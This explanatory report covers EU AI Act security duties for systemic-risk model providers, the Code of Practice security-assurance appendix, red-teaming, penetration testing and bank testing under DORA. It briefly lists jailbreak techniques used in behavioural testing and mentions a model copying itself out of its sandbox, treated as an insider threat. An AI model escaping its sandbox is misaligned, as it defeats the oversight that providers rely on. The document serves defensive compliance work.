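# Security testing and assurance duties for providers of systemic-risk AI models in the EU

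## The EU security duty and who must meet it

The EU AI Act is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. Part of it applies to companies that develop general-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Gemini. These models can do a wide range of tasks, and other firms build them into their products. A company that develops such a model and places it on the EU market is a *provider*. Every provider must draw up technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training content. Providers of the most capable models have further duties, including protecting the model from theft and unauthorised access.

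The Act states this security duty in a single clause. The detail comes from the Safety and Security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, which the European Commission published on 10 July 2025. Companies that sign this chapter (the Code, for short) and rely on it to show compliance are its *signatories*. They commit to protecting their models and gathering evidence that the protection works. The AI Office, a body within the Commission, supervises them.

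### Which models fall under the duty

The extra duties apply to "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk" (systemic-risk models). The Act defines a systemic risk as one that is specific to the most advanced models, can spread at scale, and has a significant impact on the EU market because of the model's reach or its effects on health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The Code requires every signatory to assess four such risks: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks, loss of human control over a model, large-scale cyberattacks, and the manipulation of large populations or powerful people.

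That definition is open to argument, so lawmakers added a numerical threshold. Under Article 51, a model is presumed to be high-impact if its training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP) (ai-act-law.eu). One FLOP is one arithmetic step, such as multiplying two numbers. CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, judged that GPT-4, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Grok 3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet all fell into the systemic-risk category. The Commission can also designate a model using other criteria listed in an annex to the Act, according to Commission guidelines reproduced by PPC Land (2025).

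The threshold is becoming outdated. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported in April that tens of models were likely to pass it within months, and that the Commission had not committed to an update although experts and EU governments had urged one. The European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* has since described the threshold as under review. Article 51 lets the Commission change the figure by delegated act, a kind of secondary rule that does not require reopening the law. Until it does, the security duty will reach more companies each year simply because training runs are getting bigger.

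The security duty mostly does not apply to firms that adapt someone else's model. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a company that modifies or fine-tunes a general-purpose model does not automatically take on all the duties of a provider.

### Why a copied model matters

A model's parameters, also known as weights, are numbers set during training and stored in files. Anyone who copies these files can run the model on their own hardware, where the provider will not see what they use it for.

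Several of the safety measures in the Code only work while the provider controls every copy of the model. Samwald and colleagues' examples include filtering the model's inputs and outputs and limiting who may use it. Both measures operate on the provider's side, so a stolen copy runs without them. Training a model to refuse dangerous requests changes the parameters themselves, so a stolen copy keeps that training, but a thief can retrain the model until it stops refusing. The Code accordingly lists vulnerability to the removal of guardrails as a source of systemic risk, alongside vulnerability to theft and poor infrastructure security. A signatory may also have to withdraw a model from the market if it turns out to be too dangerous, but it cannot withdraw a stolen copy on someone else's servers.

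All this is reasoning from how the technology works. The Code contains no estimate of how likely such a theft is.

### What the Act requires

Article 55(1) requires providers of systemic-risk models to evaluate the model, assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents and, under point (d), "ensure an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the model and its physical infrastructure (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 55*). Point (d) is the whole of the security duty, and the article does not define "adequate".

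Recitals, the numbered explanations at the front of an EU law, help courts and regulators interpret its articles but create no duties of their own. The European Commission's online text of *Recital 115* lists the dangers that lawmakers had in mind: accidental leaks, unauthorised releases, circumvention of safety measures, cyberattacks, unauthorised access and model theft. It suggests securing weights, algorithms, servers and data sets through measures such as operational security and controls on digital and physical access. The protection should cover the model's entire lifecycle, but only "if appropriate".

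Point (a) of the same article, by contrast, requires providers to evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including "conducting and documenting adversarial testing of the model". *Recital 114*, on the European Commission's site, adds that providers should do this in particular before they first place the model on the market, with internal or independent external testers as appropriate. The article therefore explicitly requires testing of the model's behaviour, but point (d) requires providers to be adequately secure without mentioning any testing of whether they are.

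### Two things called red-teaming

People in the industry use "red-teaming" for testing both a model's behaviour and a company's defences, which causes a lot of confusion. To test behaviour, a provider whose model has enough knowledge of biology to help someone make a pathogen more dangerous might hire a team to try to get that help from the model. The testers use an ordinary chat window and try role play, obscure languages, and requests split into harmless-looking pieces. If they succeed, the provider retrains the model or adds a filter.

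Suppose the provider hires a second team to try to steal the model. These testers may never prompt it. They send an engineer a link to a fake login page, use the captured password to reach the machines that hold the parameters, and try to copy the files out before the security staff notice. If they succeed, the provider has to fix its access rights and alarms, and retraining the model would not help.

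Neither team's result is evidence about the other's. A model may refuse every request from the first team and still run on a server whose contents the second team can steal in an afternoon.

The Code uses "red-teaming" in both senses. In Measure 3.2 it is one of the methods for evaluating a model, while in Appendix 4.5 it is a way to validate controls on network and physical access. Bug bounties, which are rewards for outsiders who report flaws, also appear twice, once as a way to monitor a model after release and once as a test of the company's public-facing systems. A provider's announcement that it has red-teamed a model extensively may therefore have no bearing on whether the model can be stolen.

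The boundary between safety and security is unclear in places. Recital 115 lists "circumvention of safety measures" among the concerns of cybersecurity, which could easily cover jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to answer requests it would otherwise refuse). Samwald and colleagues placed jailbreaks under a separate commitment on safety mitigations (Commitment 5) and limited the security commitment to unauthorised release, unauthorised access and theft. A model that copies itself out of its sandbox is harder to classify. The Code counts this as an insider threat, alongside dishonest employees. A provider has to test both whether the model would attempt it, which is a question about behaviour, and whether the sandbox would hold, which is a question about security.

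### The legal status of the Code

Providers must comply with Article 55 whether or not they sign the voluntary Code. The European Commission explains in *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* that it and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have confirmed the Code as an adequate tool for showing compliance. The Commission adds that signatories can expect less paperwork and more legal certainty than companies that show compliance in another way.

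The Code's opening objectives state that adherence "does not constitute conclusive evidence of compliance" with the Act. Article 55(2) attaches a "presumption of conformity", meaning that regulators will assume a provider complies, to European harmonised standards, which are formal technical standards that the Commission requests. It allows providers to rely on a code only until such a standard exists. The AI Office could therefore find that a company had followed the Code faithfully and still fallen short of "adequate" protection. Commentators sometimes miss this, and an otherwise reliable CSET explainer wrongly says that signatories enjoy the presumption.

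A provider that neither follows an approved code nor complies with a harmonised standard must demonstrate "alternative adequate means of compliance" for the Commission to assess. In practice, these means will probably be similar to what the Code requires. GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act* notes that the Code also informs how the Commission judges non-signatories' alternatives.

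As of September 2026, the Commission listed 21 signatories to the full Code of Practice, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, not the chapters on transparency and copyright, so it must show by other means that it meets the rules in those two areas. Meta had said by July 2025 that it would not sign, and it is not on the list. Fewer companies have security work to do under the Code than have signed it, because the Safety and Security chapter is relevant only to the few that provide systemic-risk models, and signing does not show that a company has one.

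The duties have applied to new models since 2 August 2025, and providers of models already on the market before that date have until 2 August 2027 to comply, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The AI Office could not enforce the duties until 2 August 2026. Its powers now include fines of up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026). The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, and Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that providers of systemic-risk models received additional questions about Article 55.

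### Commitment 6 and the Security Goal

Commitment 6 of the Code turns point (d) into practical steps for companies. Signatories commit to adequate cybersecurity for their models and physical infrastructure along the entire lifecycle, so that the systemic risks from unauthorised release, unauthorised access and theft stay acceptable. The commitment omits the recital's qualifier "if appropriate". Because the lifecycle includes development, the commitment covers models that a company has not yet released.

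The work has two steps. Under Measure 6.1 the provider writes down a *Security Goal*, a statement of which attackers its security is meant to stop. Under Measure 6.2 it puts in place security mitigations that meet the goal, including those in Appendix 4 of the Code. The appendix pairs each objective with a method. One objective, for instance, is to account for every stored copy of the parameters, and the method is a secure internal registry of all the devices and locations that hold them. Other entries call for:

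- encryption of parameters in transport and storage, with at least 256-bit security where encryption is appropriate;
- a check at least every six months on which people and software may reach the parameters;
- background checks on staff who have, or could reasonably obtain, access to unreleased parameters;
- sandboxes that keep a model from copying itself out.

A signatory may replace a listed method with another that achieves the same objective, for example because its infrastructure is unusual. It may also phase in the mitigations as its models become more capable.

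All signatories share the objectives in the appendix, but each provider sets its own Security Goal. The goal must cover non-state attackers from outside, insiders, and "other expected threat actors", and it must take account of the current and likely future capabilities of the provider's models. A provider that expects a foreign intelligence service to target its models' parameters must include that threat. But the wording does not name governments, so a provider that does not expect this could set a goal that covers only criminal gangs and disgruntled employees. The link to capabilities limits this discretion, since a low goal is hard to justify for a model that could help with weapons or large cyberattacks. Still, the provider makes the initial judgement. It also decides how much systemic risk is acceptable, because signatories define their own criteria for this under Commitment 4.

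A model is exempt from Commitment 6 if its capabilities are inferior to those of at least one model whose parameters anyone can download. For every other model, the commitment ends when the provider makes the parameters publicly available for download or securely deletes them. The exemption follows from the concern about theft, since there is little to gain from stealing a model when a better one is free. A new open model can therefore immediately exempt a competitor's closed model. Article 55(1)(d) contains no such exception, and adherence to the Code is not conclusive proof of compliance, so a provider that dropped its protections as soon as the exemption applied would be taking a legal risk.

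The last part of Appendix 4 requires signatories to obtain assurance, through measures such as red-teaming and outside reviews, that their mitigations meet the Security Goal. Each provider chooses its own goal, so test results that satisfy one company's goal could fall well short of another's.

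## What security assurance means in the Code of Practice

Appendix 4.5 of the Code is titled "Security assurance", but the Code's glossary does not define the term. NIST's *Security Assurance*, a glossary page from the US standards agency, lists six definitions, the clearest of which is "grounds for justified confidence" that a claim has been or will be achieved. Assurance therefore starts with a claim, such as "a thief who takes a disk from our data centre cannot read the model's parameters". The grounds are evidence and an argument for why it supports the claim. Engineers call a document that sets out the claim, evidence and argument an *assurance case*. By the definitions in NIST's *assurance case*, the document should also state its assumptions and be auditable, so that someone else can check the reasoning.

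### Controls, tests, audits and certificates

People confuse assurance with controls, tests, audits and certificates, and encrypted storage shows how it differs from them. Appendix 4.2 calls for encryption of stored parameters, with the keys on a Trusted Platform Module, a chip that keeps keys secret. The encryption is a *control*, and it protects the files whether or not anyone checks it. A *test* is an attempt to defeat the encryption, such as pulling a disk out of a server and trying to read the files. An *audit* compares practice with a written requirement, so an auditor might take the provider's registry of every place that holds parameters and check the encryption settings at each one. A *certificate* is a formal statement by a qualified third party that the arrangement meets a published standard.

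None of these amounts to assurance by itself. If the tester cannot read the disk, the provider has evidence about one disk on one day. To support the claim, it must also argue that its other disks have the same settings, that nobody has changed them since, and that a thief could not find the keys elsewhere. An audit would provide evidence about the settings. Even a complete argument would cover only stolen disks. A server has to decrypt the parameters to run the model, so an intruder on a live server may be able to copy them without breaking the encryption.

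Certificates can mislead in a similar way. *Making Principles Based Assurance a reality* (Duncan A, 2022) describes an assurance method that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre has built on claims, arguments and evidence. Assessors gather evidence that supports or rebuts each claim about a product. Where the evidence falls short, they report a risk that the product's users must manage. If an approved body has validated the work, the centre issues a certificate confirming that the evidence and the statement of risk came from a proper process, so a product could in principle hold the certificate even if its statement listed serious risks.

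The Code also uses "assurance" for a governance task. Under Measure 8.1, someone such as the head of internal audit gives the board assurance that the company's whole process for managing systemic risk is adequate. The board could receive this assurance without any penetration testing having taken place.

### The seven parts of Appendix 4.5

Under the appendix's opening sentence, Signatories "will obtain assurance that their security mitigations meet the Security Goal". This assurance must cover all the mitigations together and every attacker that the provider has named in its goal, so showing that the disks are encrypted is not enough.

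Seven pairs follow, each with an objective and a listed measure. Four of them produce evidence by checking other controls:

- *External security reviews* validate that the mitigations work, though this objective applies only if the provider's own expertise is inadequate.
- *Red-teaming* validates the management of network and physical access, and identifies security gaps.
- *Bug bounties* validate "network software integrity". They cover public-facing endpoints, the points at which outsiders' computers can connect to the provider's.
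- *Personnel integrity testing* validates the protections against insiders.

A fifth pair calls for a secure channel through which third parties can report security problems. The channel can provide valuable evidence, but only if someone outside happens to look for problems and chooses to report them, so a lack of reports is weak evidence of good security.

The remaining two pairs concern attacks in progress. Signatories install detection tools on all networks and devices. These can be endpoint detection and response (EDR) software, which watches individual computers for suspicious activity, an intrusion detection system, or both. A security team monitors the alerts and responds to breaches.

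It is doubtful whether detection and response count as assurance. *Assurance and Trustworthiness*, an online copy of NIST guidance, distinguishes security functionality, the features and procedures that provide protection, from security assurance, the confidence that they work as intended. On this distinction, an alarm is functionality. The drafters' choice to treat detection and response as assurance has some merit, since a provider whose tools have recorded no suspicious copying for a year knows more than a provider with no tools. How much more depends on whether the tools would have caught a skilled thief, which a year without alarms cannot establish. If a red team copies a dummy file and no alarm goes off, the year without alarms is weak evidence of security. Detection tools are better understood as controls that need testing themselves.

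The four validating pairs also leave gaps. The Code treats a model that copies itself out as an insider threat, but personnel integrity testing examines people, so it would not show a provider whether its sandboxes work. Encrypted storage has no dedicated test either, though an external review, if the provider needs one, or a red team looking for gaps could provide evidence about it. The opening sentence still covers sandboxes and encryption, so a careful provider would have to test both even though no listed measure targets them.

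### What a provider may replace

Measure 6.2 lets signatories replace a listed measure, but they must still meet the objectives and the duty in the opening sentence of Appendix 4.5. A company that did not want a public bug bounty could pay a few security researchers to examine its public-facing systems and argue that this validates the software equally well. It could not install a better firewall instead, because a firewall does not validate the software. The signatory must justify any replacement in its Model Report, which it gives the AI Office when it places a model on the market.

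The effect of each qualifier therefore depends on whether it appears in a measure or an objective. The phrase "as appropriate to mitigate systemic risks" appears in the measures for external reviews, red-teaming and bug bounties. A provider that judged red-teaming inappropriate would still have to validate its network and physical access controls another way. The condition about inadequate expertise, by contrast, is part of the objective for external reviews. A provider with adequate expertise does not have to meet that objective, so it does not need to offer an alternative to a review.

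Providers may also phase in the assurance measures, because Samwald and colleagues classed them as "additional security mitigations", which the Code allows providers to phase in. A provider could argue that an early or modest model does not yet need a full red-team exercise. That argument would be hard to defend for a frontier model, whose theft would do the most harm.

The closest the Code comes to requiring an assurance case is Measure 7.3, under which the Model Report must describe how the mitigations meet the Security Goal. Appendix 4.5 does not require signatories to write one. A description under Measure 7.3 could merely list the controls, but a good one would also include the argument that connects the test results to the goal.

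### "Regular", "frequent" and "appropriate"

External reviews must be "regular", red-teaming "frequent" and personnel integrity testing "periodic". The glossary defines none of these words. They suggest that red-teaming should happen more often than reviews, but a provider that did both once a year could plausibly argue that it complied. The drafters chose to be exact elsewhere, as with the six-month limit on access checks in Appendix 4.3.

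The glossary defines "appropriate" as "suitable and necessary" for assessing or mitigating systemic risk, whether through best practices, the state of the art or something more innovative. A provider can use the word "necessary" to justify leaving out a test that would add nothing. The glossary defines "best practice", rather circularly, as the methods that providers of systemic-risk models accept as the best at the time. If the leading companies all accepted annual red-teaming as the best approach, it would count as best practice even if attackers were improving every month.

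Other parts of the Code raise the standard. Signatories recognise that appropriate measures will often require at least the state of the art, which the glossary places beyond best practice. They also accept that any guidance from the AI Office is relevant to interpreting the text. In a statement reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the chairs and vice-chairs who led the drafting called on the AI Office to provide such guidance on an ongoing basis, and on the Commission to review the chapter regularly, for example every two years. The guidance or a review could specify how often "frequent" means.

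### Whether the Code requires penetration testing

Appendix 4 does not use the term "penetration testing", even though this is among the most common kinds of security test. A penetration test is an authorised attempt to find and exploit weaknesses in a defined set of systems.

The objective attached to red-teaming comes close to requiring penetration testing as well. Half of that objective is "security gap identification", and red-teaming is not the best method for that. A red team that simulates a real attacker needs only one route to its target and may leave the others unexplored once it has found one. Penetration testers work through a defined set of systems and report each weakness they find. A provider that took the objective seriously would probably want both kinds of testing.

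The drafting history supports the same conclusion. Under two earlier drafts, signatories were to align their assurance measures with a NIST testing guide by Souppaya and Scarfone (2008), which lists "penetration testing" as its first keyword. The final text does not cite the guide, and the glossary does not define red-teaming, so a provider could run an ordinary penetration test and call it red-teaming. If the provider called it a penetration test, it would have to defend the test as a replacement for red-teaming that also validates physical access, which many penetration tests do not cover.

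### From the first draft to the final text

The Code's assurance clause changed with each new draft. The drafters published the first draft on 14 November 2024 and the second on 19 December, according to the European Commission's *Second Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2024). They published the third on 11 March 2025, according to CADE's *EU Releases Third Draft of General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025).

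| | November 2024 | December 2024 | March 2025 | July 2025 (final) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status of the listed measures | Possible examples | Minimum list | "Illustrative examples" | Default, replaceable |
| Level of security | Proportional to risk | RAND SL3 | At least RAND SL3 or equivalent | Provider's own Security Goal |
| External reviews | Accredited | Frequent, by an accredited third party | Regular, by an independent external party, as necessary | Regular, independent, as appropriate, if internal expertise is inadequate |
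| Red-teaming | Ongoing | Frequent | Frequent, as necessary | Frequent, as appropriate |
| Bug bounties | None | Competitive | Competitive, as necessary | Competitive, for public-facing endpoints, as appropriate |
| Personnel integrity testing | None | None | None | Periodic |
| NIST testing standards | None | Named | Named | None |

The *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) addressed security assurance only in a phrase, which said that security mitigations "could entail" assurance through ongoing red-teaming and accredited reviews. It left open which cybersecurity standards should apply and raised the question of how these should differ from standards in other fields.

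Respondents wanted something more concrete, and the *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* set a specific security level. Signatories would have to meet SL3, one of the security levels defined by the research organisation RAND, and test their readiness against well-resourced non-state attackers and insiders. The assurance measures also included a public whistleblower policy for security concerns, which later versions of the clause omit. The drafters wrote that they expected feedback on the level they had chosen.

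*Key opportunities for improvement in the EU AI Act's second draft*, an unsigned industry comment in the German parliament's lobby register, criticised the security measures as "overly prescriptive". It asked for measures based on risk and outcomes, with the details left to technical standards such as ISO 27001 where feasible. Its specific complaint was about protecting stored parameters, and it did not single out the assurance clause.

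The *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) went a long way towards addressing this criticism. In response to feedback about prescriptiveness, it adopted an outcome-based approach focused on SL3. Reviews, red-teaming and bug bounties became optional examples, provided a signatory reached the required level. External reviewers had to be independent but no longer needed accreditation.

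The final text, published in July, lets the provider choose the level and applies the measures by default, whereas the March draft fixed the level and made the measures optional. The final text cites RAND's report only as an example of guidance with which a provider can compare its mitigations in the Model Report. The industry comment's request to defer to standards also failed, as Appendix 4 names no ISO or NIST standard. The chairs' statement mentions "difficult trade-offs" and "challenging legal constraints", but does not explain why SL3 was removed.

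On balance, the change weakened the clause, because without a common level outsiders cannot compare two providers' assurance. But the change also added personnel integrity testing, and the explicit objectives make it harder for a provider to replace a test with a measure that doesn't test anything.

The access requirement in Appendix 4.3 also became stricter about timing but weaker about the type of review. The December draft would have required signatories to *audit* access "on a regular basis". The March draft added a six-month limit. The final text keeps that limit but only requires signatories to *check* access, which the team in charge of access can easily do on its own work.

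Companies that sell security testing also took part. HackerOne, which runs bug bounties for clients, says in *The EU’s GPAI Code of Practice Highlights A Security-Centered Approach to AI* that it urged the drafters to include red-teaming, vulnerability disclosure and bug bounties, and that the final text reflects many of its recommendations. HackerOne's influence is hard to judge because red-teaming was already in the first draft.

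### A worked example

A provider that wants assurance for the claim "an organised criminal group cannot copy the parameters" first has to decide how strong the group is. The glossary defines the "non-state external threats" that every Security Goal must cover as operations comparable to ten experienced cybersecurity professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million. These attackers already have major infrastructure for cyberattacks, but no access to the target. A group with a larger budget falls outside this definition, so the provider has to include it only if it expects such an attacker.

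The provider can then split the claim into smaller ones and look for evidence for each.

| Smaller claim | Main controls | Evidence under Appendix 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| The group cannot enter the network with stolen passwords or malware | Multi-factor login, email filtering, software updates (4.1) | Red-teaming |
| It cannot break in through public-facing software | Security review of interfaces, limits on output rates (4.3) | Bug bounties, reports from outsiders |
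| It cannot reach the machines in person | Restricted access to data centres (4.2) | Red-teaming |
| It cannot bribe or plant an employee | Background checks, training, few people with direct access (4.3 and 4.4) | Personnel integrity testing |
| It cannot read the files it steals | Encryption, protected keys (4.2) | No dedicated test; possibly red-teaming or an external review |
| The provider will notice an intruder in time | Copying alerts (4.2), detection tools and response team (4.5) | Red-teaming without warning to the defenders |

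The group needs only one way in, so the provider can keep it out only if all four claims about entry hold. Encryption and detection are there in case one of those claims fails.

If a provider hires five testers for six weeks and they fail to reach the model's parameters, the result supports the claims about entry. But the attacker described in the glossary has twice as many people and several months, so the provider has to argue that its security would also hold against that attacker. This is easier to argue if the testers start with an ordinary employee's account, which saves them the weeks that real attackers might spend getting in.

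Suppose the testers do get in, using a password captured on a fake login page, and copy the files unnoticed. This disproves the claims about network entry and detection. The main claim might still hold if the files were encrypted and the testers couldn't get the keys, but the provider would then be relying on encryption, and Appendix 4.5 has no dedicated test for that.

The structure also depends on the table covering every route an attacker could take. A gang might break into a software supplier and hide malicious code in an update, which the provider would then install under its own policy of regular updates. The only supplier measure in Appendix 4 is background checks on contractors. A red team free to choose its route might try this attack, but a provider working through the appendix entry by entry could easily miss it.

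## Penetration tests, red-teaming, bug bounties and staff integrity tests

A provider can authorise someone to attack its defences to find out whether a criminal gang could steal its model. It can order a penetration test, hire a red team, open a bug bounty or test the integrity of its staff. Companies that sell these services use the names loosely, but the methods typically differ as follows.

| | Penetration test | Security red-teaming | Bug bounty | Personnel integrity test |
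|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | A defined set of systems | The whole organisation, including staff and buildings | Systems the company lists, usually public-facing software | Staff with sensitive access, and the controls around them |
| Goal | Find and exploit as many weaknesses as possible | Reach one agreed target by any permitted route | Find a flaw that earns a reward | See what happens when someone is tempted or misuses access |
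| What testers know | Often a lot, including documentation and test accounts | What a real attacker could learn, plus agreed help | Only public information | Staff roles and internal rules |
| Do defenders know? | Usually | No, apart from a few managers | They know about the programme, but not who will probe what or when | No |
| Output | A ranked list of weaknesses | An account of the attack beside what the defenders noticed | Separate reports of single flaws | A record of how staff and controls reacted |

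### Penetration tests

Suppose researchers at a provider use an internal web application to request access to model parameters. The provider hires two penetration testers for two weeks, gives them the documentation and a few test accounts, and asks them to find every way around the access rules. They test the application function by function. Their report lists each weakness and explains how serious it is, how they exploited it and how to fix it.

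Penetration tests serve Appendix 4.5's objective of identifying security gaps, although the appendix does not name them. They also help validate the integrity of internal network software, which a public bug bounty would not reach.

Penetration tests are less effective at assessing attacks that combine several systems or exploit staff. According to *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1190* (2025), which sets technical standards for testing financial institutions, conventional penetration tests often examine a single system in isolation. They do not assess a targeted attack on a whole organisation, including its people and processes. A provider's web application could be secure while its help desk gives new passwords to impostors. Security staff also usually know about the test, so the provider does not learn whether they would notice a real intruder.

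### Bug bounties

A company that runs a bug bounty publishes a list of systems, rules for testing them and a scale of rewards. Outsiders look for flaws in those systems, and the company typically pays the first person to report each one. The main advantage over hiring a couple of penetration testers is the number and variety of people who take part. A popular bounty might attract hundreds of researchers over several years, including some who specialise in one obscure kind of flaw.

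A public bug bounty can only cover systems the public can already reach, such as a provider's website, its apps and the interface through which customers send prompts. Inviting strangers to probe these adds little risk, because attackers probe them anyway. A provider could not sensibly extend the invitation to its data centres, because guards could not distinguish participants from real intruders and the building may belong to a cloud company. It also could not let strangers test its engineers by offering them bribes. A bounty therefore provides little evidence about the threat from insiders, who already have accounts and do not need to break in through the website.

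Even on public-facing systems, a bug bounty tests for individual flaws rather than whole attacks. The rules usually require researchers to stop once they have shown that a flaw exists, so the provider does not learn how far an attacker could have gone or whether an alarm would have gone off. A year without reports may only mean that the rewards are too low to attract skilled researchers. The provider can interpret such a year better if it records how many people took part and how much it offered for the most serious flaws.

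HackerOne runs both public and private bounty programmes. A private programme typically admits only researchers whom the company offering the bounty has invited. Samwald and colleagues wanted bounties to encourage "public participation in security testing", so a private programme would probably count as a replacement. However, it lets a company show a few trusted researchers internal systems that it could not open to the public.

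### Personnel integrity testing

Appendix 4.5 calls for "periodic personnel integrity testing" without describing it. Police forces use the term "integrity test" for a staged opportunity to misbehave, such as giving an officer a wallet full of cash and checking whether the officer turns in all of it. Some employers use it for questionnaires meant to measure honesty.

The measure's objective favours staged tests, because signatories are to validate their "insider threat security mitigations", which include training in recognising and reporting insider threats. A provider would learn something about its employees from a questionnaire, but not much about whether the training works.

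In one kind of staged test, a tester posing as an outsider offers an engineer a reward for a harmless internal document. The provider checks whether the engineer refuses and reports the approach, as their training should have taught them. In another kind, the provider asks a trusted employee to simulate a theft by trying to copy a harmless file that they have no business reason to access. This test assumes that an employee is dishonest and checks whether access limits stop the copying, whether an alert goes off, and whether a colleague asks questions. It is kinder to staff and arguably more useful, since no provider can be sure that all its employees are honest.

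Good results from integrity tests that stage temptations are weak evidence on their own. Suppose 40 people can access the model's parameters and each independently has a 1 percent chance of accepting a bribe. If all 40 were offered one, the chance that at least one would accept is about a third. A test of all 40 would therefore have about a two-thirds chance of a perfect score, so that score would not rule out a serious risk.

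Providers have several reasons not to publish the results of staff integrity tests. If only a few dozen people have access to unreleased parameters, colleagues could work out who failed. Criminals could use a published failure rate to judge whether approaching staff is worth the effort, and describing the scenario would spoil it for future tests. Publication could also cause disputes with employees who feel tricked by their employer. Providers can still disclose that they run such tests, how often, and whether the tests examine the controls or only the people.

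### A red-team exercise at an AI developer

Vendors do not always separate security red-teaming from tests of a model's behaviour. When HackerOne explains the Code's red-teaming measure, for example, it cites exercises for Anthropic and Snap that uncover "model weaknesses". If that means weaknesses in how the models respond to prompts, the exercises would not serve the measure's objective, which is to validate network and physical access management.

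The European Central Bank's *TIBER-EU Framework* (2025) sets out a detailed procedure for testing an organisation's defences. TIBER stands for Threat Intelligence-Based Ethical Red teaming. The bank designed the framework mainly for financial institutions, but organisations in other sectors can use it. An AI developer could adapt the procedure as follows.

A few of the provider's managers, known as the *control team*, plan the exercise and keep it secret, including from the security staff who are supposed to catch intruders. Outside researchers study who might attack the provider and how. The testers, preferably also outsiders, carry out the attack.

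The goal of the test should be to steal a harmless marker file rather than the real parameters, because stealing the parameters would leave a copy on the testers' machines. The control team places the marker beside the parameters, with the same access rights, encryption and monitoring, so anyone who can read the marker could also have read the parameters. The marker should be about as large as a real parameter file, because a small file would not trigger an alarm designed to catch large transfers.

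The control team chooses an attacker from the Security Goal, such as the ten-person group that every goal must cover. The outside researchers then turn this attacker into scenarios that describe who the attackers are, what they want and how similar groups have behaved.

**Setting rules and safety limits.** The testers may not open the real parameters, interrupt a training run, read customers' prompts or threaten staff. They carry a letter of authorisation in case guards catch them, and both sides name someone who can halt the exercise at any hour. If the provider rents computers from a cloud company, that company must also agree. Testers who find a route to the parameters know something that criminals would pay for, so the ECB expects strict control over who can read the final reports. It also expects testers to delete captured passwords and remove any software they planted.

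**Running the exercise.** The testers try to get into the provider's systems and reach the marker, and they update the control team at least weekly. If they get stuck, the control team can give them a *leg-up*, such as an ordinary employee's account, so they can test the next barrier. Leg-ups make the exercise more realistic, because real attackers may have more time and fewer ethical limits. The control team has to record each leg-up, because it shows that a barrier held for as long as the testers attacked it.

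**Recording what the defenders saw.** The testers log all their actions. After the attack ends, the control team tells the security staff, who search their own records for traces of it. The combined timeline might look like this:

| Week | What the testers did | What the defenders recorded | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Gained an employee's access to the office network | Nothing | Nobody noticed the entry |
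| 6 | Failed to reach the research network and received a leg-up | Two blocked attempts | The barrier held |
| 9 | Read the marker file | An alert, which an analyst dismissed as a false alarm | The tool worked but the response failed |
| 10 | Copied the marker to a machine outside the company in two hours | An alert; staff cut the connection after three hours | The response came too late |

If the provider reported only that the testers had reached their target, it would leave out most of what the test found. The separation between its networks worked, and its detection tools caught the two most important steps. The main weakness was in how people handled the alerts, so buying another detection tool would probably have wasted money.

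**Fixing and retesting.** The testers and the security staff replay the attack together and discuss what the testers would have done with more time. The provider then gives each weakness an owner and a deadline, and looks for the underlying cause. For example, if an analyst dismissed an alert because 400 others arrived that day, a reminder to be careful will not fix the problem. Once the fixes are in place, the testers tell the defenders in advance and repeat the steps that succeeded, which shows whether the provider has closed those gaps. The provider needs another unannounced exercise to find out whether its staff would catch a different attack.

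Even a good exercise leaves a lot untested, and the ECB describes its tests as "snapshots rather than comprehensive assessments". If no scenario involves entering a building, the exercise does not validate physical access management, which the Code's objective explicitly includes.

### How the EU tests its banks

The EU's most developed rules on security red-teaming apply to finance. The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since 17 January 2025, requires selected financial institutions to undergo *threat-led penetration testing*. Despite its name, this is a form of red-teaming. The testers use research on who might target the institution to imitate real attackers, and the defenders do not know about the test.

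The TIBER-EU framework explains how to carry out the tests in practice but, unlike DORA and the Commission's technical standards, is not binding. The ECB first published it in 2018, and the ECB's *TIBER-EU Framework updated to align with DORA* (2025) announced a revision to match the new standards.

The standards require these tests only of some institutions, including systemically important banks, central securities depositories and payment institutions that handled more than €150 billion in each of the previous two years. Authorities can exempt an institution if its risks do not justify a test. Article 24 of DORA (Advisera, *Full Text of DORA Regulation*) separately requires all financial institutions except microenterprises to run a broader testing programme.

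The selected institutions must undergo a threat-led test at least every three years, although the supervisor can change this interval. Article 26, as reproduced in Springlex's *Advanced testing of ICT tools, systems and processes based on TLPT* (2022), requires each test to cover several or all of the institution's critical functions and to take place on live production systems.

The European Commission divides a test into preparation, testing and closure, with the testing phase in two parts:

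1. *Preparation.* After the authority notifies the institution, it has three months to submit a project plan and six months to submit the scope, which its board must approve.
2. *Threat intelligence.* Over about four weeks, an outside company researches likely attackers and proposes scenarios. The institution selects at least three, of which no more than one may rest on a hypothetical future threat.
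3. *Red-team test.* The testers write an attack plan and then attack for at least 12 weeks.
4. *Closure.* The testers report within four weeks. Within ten weeks of the end of the attack, the defenders write their own report and both sides replay the attack. Once the authority has assessed the reports, the institution has eight weeks to submit a summary and a plan for fixing the weaknesses.

An institution that used all the available time would need well over a year.

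An external testing team needs a manager with at least five years of experience in penetration testing and red-teaming, and at least two other testers with two years each. Together they must have taken part in at least five earlier assignments, and they must be insured against misconduct and negligence. According to Hannes Snellman's *Digital operational resilience testing*, Article 27 also requires testers to be certified by an accreditation body or follow a formal code of conduct or ethical framework. In exceptional circumstances, an institution can hire external testers who do not meet all of the Commission's detailed criteria, provided it takes steps to reduce the resulting risks.

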